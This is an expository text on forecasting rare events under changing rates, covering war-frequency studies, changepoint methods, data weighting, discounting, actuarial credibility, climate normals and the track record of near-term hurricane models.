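Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel reach the opposite conclusion in *After the Hemoclysm*. They object that the Correlates of War list leaves out many nineteenth-century wars because it counts only states that Britain or France recognised at the time. It lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They use Project Mars, a newer dataset that drops the recognition rule and lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. In this dataset, 1.34 wars began per year up to 1950 and 0.80 per year afterwards. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of so few wars after 1950 would be below 0.01%.

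The evidence is weaker for bigger wars. For those above the median size, Spagat and colleagues report a chance of about 3%, but they treat the old rate as known exactly. The test that allows for error in both rates gives about 6%. For the very largest wars, they find no significant decline in the raw counts, though the evidence for one is stronger when they divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects to that adjustment because population has grown so much that dividing by it almost always makes violence appear to fall. Much of the dispute is about which wars to count and how to measure them. Conventional wars as a whole probably became less frequent, but we can't tell from the record whether the most destructive ones did.

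The choice of 1950 needs the same scrutiny as the choice of a magnitude cutoff. Spagat and colleagues chose it partly because of earlier searches for breaks in battle deaths. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, had found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change in the Correlates of War data. Hjort told the University of Oslo magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds data on how often people used relevant words, to narrow the date. This helps only if word use and battle deaths changed at the same time, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

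In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) gave their algorithm no candidate dates, to avoid imposing a modern view of which moments mattered. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. In their first tests on simulated data with a single break, most existing methods failed to find exactly one. War sizes are hard for such methods because a few enormous wars dominate the totals.

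Jacobs and Chen took the other approach and suggested breaks at 1914 and 1939, the years the world wars began. Their algorithm found breaks at 1913 and 1946 and dropped several others that the standard version had found. The result is tidier, but 1914 and 1939 stand out to us largely because of the deaths that followed, so suggesting them to an algorithm that then analyzes those deaths comes close to counting the same evidence twice.

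### Why a failed test settles little

A test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, is often low for rare events. If the rate in the invented record had doubled to 0.4, the last five years would have had only a 14% chance of containing four or more events. A forecaster who waited for that many events would usually have missed the doubling.

The same applies to wars. If the rate of large wars had halved in 1940, a test at the 5% level would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the change by 2003, even with the earlier rate known exactly. Clauset acknowledges that any test is weak with so few large wars, and says that the record rules out a dramatic change but not a smaller one, which evidently includes a halving. He considers adding civil wars to enlarge the sample, but rejects the idea because they have different causes and tend to be smaller.

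Spagat and colleagues calculated that, for wars above the median size, their test has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall in the rate. They conclude that the lack of a significant result for the largest wars is at most weak evidence that nothing changed.

When the counts are this uninformative, the probability of a change depends mostly on the prior, and a known cause is a good reason to raise the prior. Suppose the forecaster learns that the town paved over its fields in year 50, and thinks that such paving changes the flood rate about half the time. The Bayes factor is still 1.7, but the probability of a change rises from 16% to 63%. The forecast rate rises from 0.29 to 0.41 floods a year, and the chance of a flood next year from 24% to 32%.

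The cause has to be one that the forecaster would have expected to matter before seeing the counts. Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War taught the great powers to keep their conflicts limited. Their case is stronger because they draw on historians who had made similar arguments long before the statistical searches picked out 1950. But Clauset points out that other forces, such as fraying alliances and democracies sliding into autocracy, make war more likely, so someone looking for a reason for a rise in risk since 1950 could also have found one.

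## Weighting old and recent data

*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) recounts an exchange from May 2023 between the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee and Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist. The chair asked whether an institution more than 300 years old really looked at only the last 30 years when it judged the risks to inflation. Pill answered that policy had been different before those three decades of inflation targeting. The last 30 years were a sensible sample of how the Bank behaves, but a poor sample of shocks, because up to 2019 they had included none on the scale of COVID-19 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023, and the actual figure was 10.2%.

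Forecasters can give old data less weight without ignoring them, so they don't have to choose between using 30 years of data and 300. How much less depends on how the rate changes and how noisy the recent data are.

### The best window under steady drift

Suppose a rate rises by a constant amount d each year and now stands at λ. An average over the last w years has a variance of about λ/w. It describes the middle of the window, w/2 years ago, so it is too low by dw/2. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

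λ/w + d²w²/4

This is smallest where its derivative, −λ/w² + d²w/2, equals zero, so the best window is

w = (2λ/d²)^(1/3)

For counts of events, this supplies the constant missing from Han and colleagues' rule, in which the best window is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the speed of change. If the current rate is 0.5 events a year and drifts by 0.01 each year, the best window is about 21.5 years.

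| Window | Random error | Bias | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 10 years | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 21.5 years | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 40 years | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

(The random error is really a little smaller, because the rate used to be lower. The correction takes the same amount off the squared error of every window, so the best window stays the same.)

Nobody knows d exactly, but a rough guess is good enough. Any window between 15 and 30 years has a typical miss within about 6% of the smallest possible. A forecaster who thinks the drift is twice as fast as it is will use 13.6 years, which makes the typical miss 9% larger than the smallest possible. One who thinks it is half as fast will use 34 years, which makes it 12% larger.

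Richer data make it possible to estimate the drift. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) does this for economic models that condense many variables into a few. The method uses a long pilot window to estimate the current values of the model's coefficients and how they are changing. It then picks the shorter window whose forecast is closest to the one those estimates imply. In simulations, this reduced forecast errors substantially. In the example above, 21.5 years would contain only about eight events, far too few to reveal a drift of 0.01 a year, so the forecaster would have to take d from similar cases or from knowledge of the cause.

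### Keeping old data after a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding all data from before a break at a known date, as is standardly advised, can make forecasts worse. The old data are more useful if the break was small or recent, or if the new data are noisier than the old.

To see why, suppose the forecaster gives the old rate a weight of a and the new rate a weight of 1 − a. Let V_old and V_new be the variances of the two estimated rates, and D the size of the jump. The mean squared error is a²(V_old + D²) + (1 − a)²V_new, and the best weight on the old rate is

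a = V_new / (V_new + V_old + D²)

The old rate never gets zero weight unless the new one is free of noise. If the rate was 0.2 for 50 years and then jumped, the best weights are:

| New rate | Years since the jump | Best weight on the old rate | Typical miss, new data only | Typical miss, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 52% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 21% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
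| 0.8 | 20 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In the first row, the rate has more than doubled, but the best weight on the old record is still slightly more than half. The best weight also depends on the direction of the change. If the rate had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, the best weight on the old rate after five years would be only 29%. The variance of a Poisson count equals its rate, so a lower rate gives less noisy data.

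In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derive the equivalent rule for observations that are equally noisy before and after the break. Observations on the same side of the break get equal weight. Each new observation gets 1 + ns² times the weight of an old one, where n is the number of old observations and s is the size of the break divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

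They also give the best single window for a forecaster who weights all the observations in it equally. With 95 observations before the break and five after, the best window is the whole record if the break is smaller than about a third of the noise. If the break is half the noise, the best window contains about eight observations, three of them from before the break. If the break is as large as the noise, the window barely extends back past it. For a break twice the size of the noise, using only the five new observations is almost as good as using the best weights. Either method reduces the squared forecast error by 74% compared with weighting all the data equally.

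These rules depend on the size of the jump, which forecasters must in practice estimate from the data, usually along with its date. If they knew the old rate and the size of the jump, they could calculate the new rate and would not need weights. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a method that used such estimates to balance bias against variance usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. Methods that first estimated the date of the break did well when breaks were large, but averaging forecasts from many windows was better when breaks were small.

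Pesaran and colleagues find that an error in the date of a break generally does more harm than an error in its size. They therefore work out the best weights for every possible break date and average them. The averaged weights rise gradually towards the present, even though each possible break is abrupt. They tested this method on forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009. Forecasts that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, and the averaged weights gave the largest improvement over equal weighting.

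After several breaks, the best weighting does not always give the most weight per observation to the most recent regime. If a rate went from 0.2 to 0.8 and then settled at 0.5, data from the first regime would underestimate the current rate and data from the second would overestimate it, so a mixture of the two can give a good estimate.

### Discounting

Discounting avoids having to choose a cutoff date. The forecaster keeps two running totals, one of events and one of years. Each year they multiply both totals by δ (delta), a number slightly below one, and then add the new events to the first total and 1 to the second. The estimated rate is the first total divided by the second. An event from k years ago therefore counts δ^k times as much as one from this year.

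The totals can also serve as the two parameters of a gamma distribution for the forecaster's beliefs about the rate. Multiplying both by δ leaves the average rate unchanged but widens the distribution, which is reasonable if the rate may have moved since the last count. In a long record, the total of years settles at 1/(1 − δ), one measure of the effective sample size, which is 20 years for δ = 0.95 and 10 years for δ = 0.90.

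For the record of ten events in 50 years and then four in five, with the events of each period spread evenly, the results are:

| δ | Effective years | Effective events | Rate per year | Chance of an event next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 55 | 14 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.98 | 33.5 | 9.6 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 45% |

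Another measure of effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, with the weights scaled to sum to one. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, use it to analyse windows, discounting and other weighting schemes together. They split the avoidable part of the forecast error into a learning error, which grows as the effective sample shrinks, and a drift error, which depends only on the weights and on how the process has changed. Because a small effective sample supports only a simple model, a forecaster who discounts heavily should also estimate fewer parameters.

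By this measure, discounting has an effective sample of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), or 39 years for δ = 0.95. That is about twice the first measure, and the two measure different things. The discounted estimate has the same random error as a plain 39-year average, and its data have the same average age, so the two methods do equally well under steady drift. They differ after a recent jump. In the 10-and-4 record, the last 39 years give a rate of 0.28, while discounting gives 0.34 because it puts nearly twice as much weight on the last five years.

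Discounting is also a special case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that moves while the measurements of it are noisy. In its simplest form, the true rate takes a small random step up or down each year. Winkler (1973), in *A Bayesian Approach to Nonstationary Processes*, sets out the two stages of the calculation in general terms. The forecaster first updates their belief about the current rate on the new data. They then carry the belief forward a year through the assumed process of change, which makes it less certain. For the simple filter, the update is

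new estimate = old estimate + G × (this year's count − old estimate)

where G, the gain, is the share of the surprise that the forecaster accepts as a real change. The gain is high at first, when the forecaster knows little, and then settles at a constant. From then on the filter is the same as discounting with δ = 1 − G.

The right δ therefore depends on how much of the yearly variation is real change in the rate rather than noise. Pesaran and colleagues show that, at this δ, the variance of the rate's yearly step divided by the variance of the noise equals (1 − δ)²/δ. If the rate is about 0.25 events a year, the noise in a yearly count has a standard deviation of 0.5. A δ of 0.95 then suits a rate that typically moves by about 0.03 a year, and a δ of 0.90 suits one that moves by about 0.05. The match is only approximate for counts this small, but forecasters can check the implied yearly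 movement against what they know of the process.

Discounting adjusts slowly after a break because a model of small random steps describes a jump poorly. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, it takes more than 13 years to close half of the gap between the old rate and the new. In the earlier comparison, with five observations after a break twice the size of the noise, it reduced the squared forecast error by only 13%, while the best weights reduced it by 74%. But unlike discounting, the best weights require the forecaster to know about the break.

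### Credibility weighting

Actuaries face the same problem when an employer with a long record of few injuries has a bad year. Their method, credibility, gives the recent rate a weight of Z:

forecast = Z × recent rate + (1 − Z) × old rate

The weight on the recent data is Z = n/(n + K), where n is the number of recent years and K is the variance of the noise in a single year divided by the variance of the true rates. If true rates vary a lot from case to case, K is small and a few years of data get most of the weight. If nearly all the variation is noise, K is large and the forecast stays close to the old rate. The formula resembles the rule for a single break but replaces the unknown jump with the typical size of such jumps, which the forecaster can estimate from other cases.

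Suppose a study of many towns found that, after paving, true flood rates scattered around the old rate of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise variance of a yearly count at that rate is 0.2, so K = 0.2/0.2² = 5. With five years of data, Z is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.5 floods a year, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. If the standard deviation were 0.1, K would be 20, Z would be 0.2, and the forecast would be 0.32.

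The remaining weight can go to a rate other than the town's own old one. Insurers usually give it to the average for the customer's class. The four similar towns that paved earlier had 0.3 floods a year. If true rates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.2, Z is 0.4 and the forecast is again 0.5. Credibility thus lets a forecaster combine a narrow reference class with a broad one instead of choosing between them.

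Ordinary credibility gives every recent year the same weight, which is a mistake if the true rate keeps changing. Mahler (1990), in *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, used baseball to show how much this can matter. Sixteen major-league teams played about 150 games a year from 1901 to 1960, so their losing percentages form long, complete records, which are rare in insurance. The teams differed in quality. If they had all been equally good, about 95% of them would have had a 60-year average between 49% and 51%, but only three did.

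Mahler then tested whether each team's true rate had stayed the same. He divided its record into twelve five-year blocks and compared the number of losses in each. For every team, the chance of such large differences at a constant rate was below 0.2%. He also measured how well one season's results predicted those of a later season. The correlation was about 0.64 for seasons one year apart, 0.29 for five years and 0.1 for ten, at which point he could no longer distinguish it from zero. (It rose again slightly at 15 to 20 years, which he could not explain.)

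These correlations imply that old seasons add very little. The best forecast from one past season explains about 41% of the variation in the next season's results. Adding a second season raises this to 43%, and a third adds less than one percentage point. With two seasons, the best weights are about 54% on the latest, 16% on the one before and 30% on the league average. Flood forecasts need data from much further back, because a decade may contain only two floods, while a single baseball season contains about 150 games.

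*Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters* (Klugman, 2014), a study note for actuaries, applies ordinary credibility and exponential smoothing, another name for discounting, to the 30 Major League Baseball teams that played from 1998 to 2013. Ordinary credibility gives a team's own 16-year average a weight of 0.84 and the league average the rest. Exponential smoothing gives the latest season a weight of 0.67 and the two before it 0.22 and 0.07. Of the four teams for which Klugman gives forecasts, the methods disagree most about the Tampa Bay Rays, who averaged under 65 wins in their first ten seasons and nearly 92 in the next six, after new owners and managers took over. Credibility predicts 75.7 wins for 2014 and smoothing predicts 91.5.

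The Rays won 77. The Kansas City Royals won 89 that season, and this time the smoothing forecast of 81 was closer than the credibility forecast of 71. Two teams in one season are too few to show which method is better, but the Rays' result shows that even a run of six good years may not continue. Klugman recommends neither method for an abrupt change with a known cause. The analyst should first adjust the data for that change, then use these methods for the movements that remain unexplained.

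### Choosing the weights by past performance

A forecaster can also choose a window or a discount rate by testing which would have predicted best. This means forecasting each year in the record using only earlier data and scoring every candidate. Pesaran and Timmermann do this with the last quarter of each simulated record. They warn that a long scoring period favours methods that worked before the process changed, while the ranking from a short one depends on luck.

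When events are rare, luck can decide which weighting appears to predict better, even if the rate seems to have quadrupled. If the four recent events in the 10-and-4 record fell in four different years, discounting at 0.90 makes the last five years' counts only about twice as probable as weighting all the data equally does. That is hardly enough to choose between forecasts of 36% and 22%.

With more data, the window can change as conditions do. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, forecast the size of rare large losses on investments. Their rule prefers a long window unless recent data count clearly against it:

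1. Estimate the risk from a long window and from each shorter, more recent one.
2. On the data in each shorter window, compare how well the two estimates fit.
3. Resample the shorter window's data many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.
4. Use the longest window that is never worse by more than this.

The method reacted faster than fixed windows to the 2008 financial crisis and to COVID-19, and it generally had lower forecast losses, though not in every simulation. Markets supply new data every trading day, but with only four floods in the recent window, the comparison would have little statistical power, so the rule would often keep the whole record even after a real change.

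The forecaster can keep several models and update their weights instead of choosing one. Each year they multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that year's count, then rescale the weights to sum to one. Suppose there are two models, with rates of 0.2 and 0.5 events a year. A year with one event multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.85, and a year with none multiplies them by 0.74. Four years with one event each and one year with none therefore multiply the odds by 8.7, which would raise the weight on the higher rate from 50% to 90%.

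But if a forecaster had given the models equal weight 55 years ago, the first 50 years would have reduced the weight on the higher rate to 0.3%, and the last five would bring it back only to 2.5%. The usual rule is built for cases where one model is right throughout, so weight shifts slowly away from a model that used to be right. The solution is to discount the scores as well, by raising the odds to the power δ each year before multiplying. With δ = 0.9 and the events spread evenly, the weight on the higher rate would now be about 75%. However, this discounting also makes the weights react more quickly to chance clusters.

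### Simple averages

Averaging with equal weights requires no scores. For the 10-and-4 record, with events spread evenly, averaging the estimates from the last 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 55 years gives 0.36 events a year, or a 31% chance of an event next year. This is close to the result of discounting at 0.95 because both methods give recent years more weight. With equal weights, this happens because the last five years appear in all eleven windows and the first five years in only one.

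Simple averages of forecasts are often more accurate than averages with carefully estimated weights, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) reviews the explanations. Estimated weights are noisy, and the error can reduce accuracy more than better weights would improve it. After an abrupt change in the process, weights that suited the old conditions may be wrong. In many studies, experts had already removed the bad forecasts, so the remaining ones deserved roughly equal weights. Researchers may also be less likely to emphasize cases where the simple average did badly.

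Qian and colleagues stress that forecasters combine forecasts for two purposes. One is to do as well as the best candidate when nobody knows which it is. The other is to beat every candidate by finding the best mixture, which takes much more data. By the formulas they cite, ignoring constants, the penalty for having to learn from the record is roughly seven times as large for the second purpose when there are five candidates and 50 past forecasts.

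The simple average does badly when one candidate is right and the others are poor, because it weights them all equally. It also depends on how many versions of the same idea are on the list. The three reference classes for the paved town gave 22%, 55% and 26%, which average 34%. If the forecaster adds a second long record that also gives 22%, the average falls to 31%, although they have learned almost nothing new. Forecasters should therefore merge near-duplicates before averaging. Qian and colleagues propose including the simple average as one of the candidates and weighting all of them by past performance, which protects against both bad weights and bad candidates.

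For a handful of rare events, equal weights are usually the sensible default. Unequal weights are best justified when there are many past forecasts to score, or when a known cause makes some of the old data irrelevant.

### Averaging two regimes

Suppose the forecaster thinks the rate is either 0.2 or 0.8 events a year, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, a rate they are sure is wrong. Using it hardly changes the forecast for next year alone. Averaging the chances of at least one event under the two rates gives 37%, and a steady rate of 0.5 gives 39%.

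The difference between using one average rate and keeping both possible rates grows with the horizon, because whichever rate is true will apply every year. At a steady rate of 0.5, the chance of ten years without an event is 0.7%, but if the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the chance is 6.8%. The chance of nine or more events in ten years is 7% with the steady rate and 20% with the two possible rates. A town that builds flood defences for a rate of 0.5 will spend too much if the true rate is 0.2 and too little if it is 0.8. AI forecasters who average a fast trend and a slow one have the same problem. For anything beyond the next period, the forecaster should calculate the probabilities under each rate separately and then average them.

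## Temperature normals and hurricane rates: two tests of weighting recent years

In the 2000s, climatologists in the United States looked for ways to give recent years more weight when estimating normal temperatures in a warming climate, and insurers there did the same when estimating how often hurricanes would strike. The temperature estimates held up much better against later data.

### Why a 30-year normal lags

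A climate normal is the official estimate of typical conditions at a place and time of year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, uses 30-year averages. *The Definition of the Standard WMO Climate Normal* reports that the WMO has recommended since 1956 that countries recompute them every ten years. Seasonal forecasters express forecasts as departures from the normal, and planners use normals to design for the decade ahead.

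An average describes the middle of its period. Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, discuss the US normals for 1971–2000, which came out in 2003 and which they expected to stay in use until about 2013. The midpoint of 1971–2000 is the end of 1985, so the normals were already 17 years out of date on release and would be 27 years out by 2013.

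Climate Central reports that, averaged across the contiguous US, every season was 0.4 to 0.7°F warmer in the 1991–2020 normals than in the 1981–2010 normals. The two periods share 20 years, so the whole rise came from replacing 1981–1990 with 2011–2020. Each of those decades makes up a third of its 30-year average, so the later one must have been 1.2 to 2.1°F warmer than the earlier one.

Livezey and colleagues measure the error of a normal as its mean squared error divided by the variance of the year-to-year noise. They treat 0.25 as the highest acceptable value, which means a typical error of half the noise's standard deviation. If the temperature rises by β standard deviations a year and the noise in each year is independent, an N-year average used τ years after its last year has an error of

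1/N + β²((N − 1)/2 + τ)²

The two terms are the random error and the squared bias, and the same trade-off between them gave the best window for event counts. Many US winter temperature trends were at least as steep as β = 0.05. At that slope, a 30-year normal has an error of 0.56 in its final year, more than twice the limit, and 1.53 ten years later.

Shortening the average to about ten years, the best length for β = 0.05, cuts the error in the final year to 0.15. The US Climate Prediction Center was already using ten years for temperature and 15 for rain and snow. But using any average assumes that the climate will stop changing, and even the best one has an error of 0.56 ten years ahead.

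### The hinge fit

Fitting a straight line to the last 30 years removes that assumption, but the result depends heavily on the first few years. The winters of 1976–77 and 1977–78 brought record cold to the eastern US and unusual warmth to the west. A line that starts with those winters exaggerates the warming in the east and understates it in the west.

Livezey and colleagues' alternative is the hinge, a line that is flat from 1940 to 1975 and then slopes:

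- Up to 1975: normal = a
- After 1975: normal = a + b × (year − 1975)

The flat part uses 35 extra years of data to set the level at which the slope starts, so the old data improve the estimate even though the temperature has since changed. The slope's starting date came from earlier studies and climate simulations of global warming, not from searching each local record for the best-fitting year.

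They compared the methods by how many years ahead each could forecast before its error passed 0.25:

| Method | Independent years | Correlation of 0.2 between successive years |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, 65 years of data | 14 | 7 |
| Straight line, 30 years of data | 7 | 3 |
| Best average, β = 0.03 | 8 | 6 |
| Best average, β = 0.05 | 3 | 2 |

This comparison favours the hinge because it assumes that temperatures were flat until 1975 and then rose in a straight line. But in some real records, such as those for winter in the Sierra Nevada and north-central Montana, temperatures rose and then seemed to level off. In those regions, the hinge gave a higher normal for 2005 than the ten-year average did.

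Wilks and Livezey (2013), in *Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes*, tested 11 alternatives to the 30-year average on US seasonal temperatures from 2006 to 2012, which had not been used to fit the methods. A plain average of the last 15 years was the best single method overall, by mean squared error. The hinge method did well in spring and summer.

The ranking also depended on the quality of the data. Livezey (2014), in *Tracking Climate Change*, says the 15-year average won overwhelmingly on regional records that still contained jumps unrelated to climate. On station records without those jumps, the 15-year average and the hinge tied, each doing best in five of 12 combinations of region and season. The 15-year average tended to be too cold, and the hinge was less biased. Wilks and Livezey suggest using the hinge where the trend is strong and the 15-year average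 elsewhere.

The test covered only seven years and did not show that either method was clearly better, but forecasters could do reasonably well with either. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now publishes normals under seven definitions in its *Supplemental Monthly Temperature Normals* and recommends that users consider the range.

### The five-year hurricane rates

Insurers estimate hurricane losses with catastrophe models, programs that simulate thousands of possible storms. Until 2005, these models estimated hurricane frequency from more than a century of landfalls. The 2004 and 2005 seasons then cost insurers over $80 billion, according to Clark (2009) in *A Review of the Performance of Near Term Hurricane Models*. In response, the three main modelling firms raised their estimates of hurricane frequency for the next five years.

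Risk Management Solutions (RMS) promoted its new rates most strongly. According to St. John (2010), *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, the firm produced them by bringing four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda for a few hours in October 2005 and asking how many hurricanes would form, and how many would reach land, from 2006 to 2010. They gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. The rate for major hurricanes (Category 3 or stronger) striking the US rose from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

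Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reported that RMS expected this to raise average annual losses by 40% across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% further north. The rating agency A.M. Best built the new rates into its test of insurers' finances. According to St. John, the industry then needed another $82 billion to pass.

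In *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers*, Jewson, Penzer and Casey provide a benchmark for how much weight these rates gave to recent years. They assumed that the landfall rate jumped in 1995 and calculated the best mixture of the rates before and after the jump. Jewson worked at RMS but wrote the paper outside his job.

| Landfalls per year | 1900–1994 | 1995–2005 | Best weight on 1995–2005 | Best mixture | RMS rate |
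|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hurricanes | 1.65 | 2.27 | 66% | 2.06 | 2.1 |
| Major hurricanes | 0.62 | 0.91 | 52% | 0.77 | 0.90 |

For all hurricanes, RMS's rate almost exactly matched the best mixture. For major hurricanes, which cause about 85% of the damage, it almost exactly matched the average of the last 11 years alone.

Even 0.77 favors the recent data too much, because the calculation treats the observed jump as the true one. Ten major hurricanes struck from 1995 through 2005, seven of them in the last two seasons. In the first nine seasons, when the active period had supposedly begun, the rate was only 0.33 a year.

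The same method failed for Category 5 hurricanes. None had struck since 1995, so the method put all the weight on the recent years and forecast a rate of zero, which Jewson and colleagues rejected as clearly wrong. Hurricane Michael hit Florida as a Category 5 storm in 2018 (NOAA, *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes*, 2024).

### Had the landfall rate changed?

The case for a higher rate rested mainly on counts for the whole Atlantic, which has many more hurricanes than the US coast. *Change-point detection in the historical hurricane number time-series*, by Nzerem, Jewson and Laepple, gives an average of 5.0 Atlantic hurricanes a year from 1970 to 1994 and 8.5 from 1995 to 2005. A rise that large is very unlikely to be chance. Landfalls rose from 1.24 to 2.27 a year, but searches of the landfall record found no significant break.

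Nzerem and colleagues showed that this did not rule out a jump in the landfall rate. They simulated 10,000 records with a jump in 1995. A test at the 1% level detected the jump in 84% of the Atlantic records but only 37% of the landfall records, simply because there are fewer landfalls. However, their baseline, 1970–1994, was a quiet period, which makes the rise look large. The recent landfall rate was 83% above the rate for those years but only 38% above the 1900–1994 average.

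The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. doubted that insurers could learn much about landfalls from Atlantic activity. In *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* (2009), he argues that the increase had occurred in the far east of the basin, a long way from land. The number of named storms in a year explained only about 21% of the variation in landfalls. Even someone who knew each year's Atlantic total in advance and assumed that a constant share would reach land would have predicted landfalls better than the long-run average did in only five of the nine years from 2000 to 2008.

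Pielke also calls the possibility of an undetectable change "rather academic". This claim is less convincing, because a 40% rise in expected losses would matter to an insurer whether or not a test could confirm it.

Scientists also disagreed about the cause of the active period. Some attributed it to a natural cycle lasting decades, and others saw a significant influence from global warming. RMS's chief research officer, Robert Muir-Wood, said the company's four experts differed on the cause but all agreed that the chance of landfall was above the long-run average. Their agreement did not settle how long the higher rate would last, because a natural cycle can reverse, while an effect of warming should persist. Pielke adds that some studies projected fewer Atlantic storms in a warmer climate, including studies led by Kerry Emanuel and Thomas Knutson, two of the four experts.

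*US Hurricanes 2025 in Review* (Pielke, 2025) quotes a NOAA laboratory's view that it is premature to conclude with high confidence that greenhouse gases have pushed Atlantic hurricane activity outside its natural range.

### Objections to the method

Consumer groups accused RMS of colluding with insurers to raise premiums. In Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007), the company replied that researchers widely agreed that hurricane activity had risen in 1995 and would stay high for at least another ten years. Reviewers for Florida's commission on hurricane models questioned how RMS had picked its experts and why there were so few. RMS withdrew the model when it learned that the reviewers planned to reject it.

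Some of the experts had second thoughts. Jim Elsner told St. John that "we were just winging it", and Emanuel said that with hindsight he would have been more sceptical. Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

RMS made the procedure more formal over time. In 2008 it asked seven experts to rank 39 statistical models and averaged the results, which lowered the rate for major hurricanes to 0.8, removing over a third of the original increase. Pielke, one of the seven, later ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. This suggests that the forecast depended mostly on which models were on the list, which Pielke thought was skewed towards high rates.

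### What the later seasons showed

The near-term rates were much too high at first. St. John reports that RMS had expected at least 11 hurricanes to strike the US by the end of 2010, but only four did, none of them major. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives insured losses of $15.2 billion for the five years, against $67.2 billion implied by RMS's model. The long-run average implied $50 billion, which was also much too high.

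RMS replied that one five-year lull did not disprove its view, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Under the Poisson model, the chance of five years without a major landfall is 1.1% at the higher rate of 0.90 a year and 4.3% at the old rate of 0.63, so the lull favoured the old rate by about four to one. Someone who considered only these two rates and was 80% sure of the higher one before the lull should still have given it about even odds afterwards.

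But the lull continued until August 2017, when Harvey became the first major hurricane to strike the continental US since Wilma in October 2005. Eleven full seasons without one favour a rate of 0.63 a year over 0.90 by about 20 to one. Such a run is surprising even at the old rate of 0.63. At that rate, it has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any 11 seasons chosen in advance, and about a 5% chance of occurring somewhere in the record since 1900.

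Then the pattern reversed, with ten major landfalls in the eight seasons from 2017 to 2024 and none in 2025. In 2026, under a very strong El Niño (a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes), the Atlantic's only hurricane was Isaias, a Category 2 storm when it reached Florida, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).

| Seasons | Major landfalls | Rate per year |
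|---|---|---|
| 1900–1994 | 59 | 0.62 |
| 1995–2005 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 2006–2016 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017–2026 | 10 | 1.00 |

A forecaster who relied on the latest decade or so would have been badly wrong in both 2006 and 2017, in opposite directions. Over all 21 seasons since 2005, the rate was 0.48 a year, closer to the long-run average than to 0.90. The swings are large enough to suggest that the true rate varies, but knowing this helps only a forecaster who can tell when the rate will change.

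RMS defended its method in InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*, written 12 years after the launch. It said that it no longer used expert elicitation, and that its method would have beaten the long-run average over the previous 50 years if applied to each five-year period in turn. This is weaker evidence than a record of real forecasts, because the modellers already knew when activity had risen and fallen. Its rival AIR Worldwide had been more cautious. In 2006 AIR began with a 40% increase in losses, but a year later it stopped forecasting sea temperatures and cut the increase to 16%.

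By 2021 RMS was combining 13 statistical models, weighted by how well each would have predicted past landfalls. Waters (2021) says in *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* that data from the 2019 and 2020 seasons helped raise the forecast for 2021 to 2025. Five major hurricanes struck in those years, compared with about three at the long-run rate. The higher forecast was in the right direction this time, but the long-run rate would produce five or more about 21% of the time, so five years of landfalls, whether quiet or busy, are too few to show whether RMS's method works.

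### Why recent years helped more with temperature

Temperature data contain a much clearer trend than hurricane landfall data. Every year supplies a reading for every place and season, and at β = 0.05 the trend in a single region's last 30 winters is about 2.4 times its standard error. The rise in major landfalls that RMS acted on, from 0.62 to 0.91 a year, was about equal to its standard error. *Year-ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers* tested different averaging windows on past landfall data and found that the best length ranged from six years to 28, so the record did not establish how many years to average.

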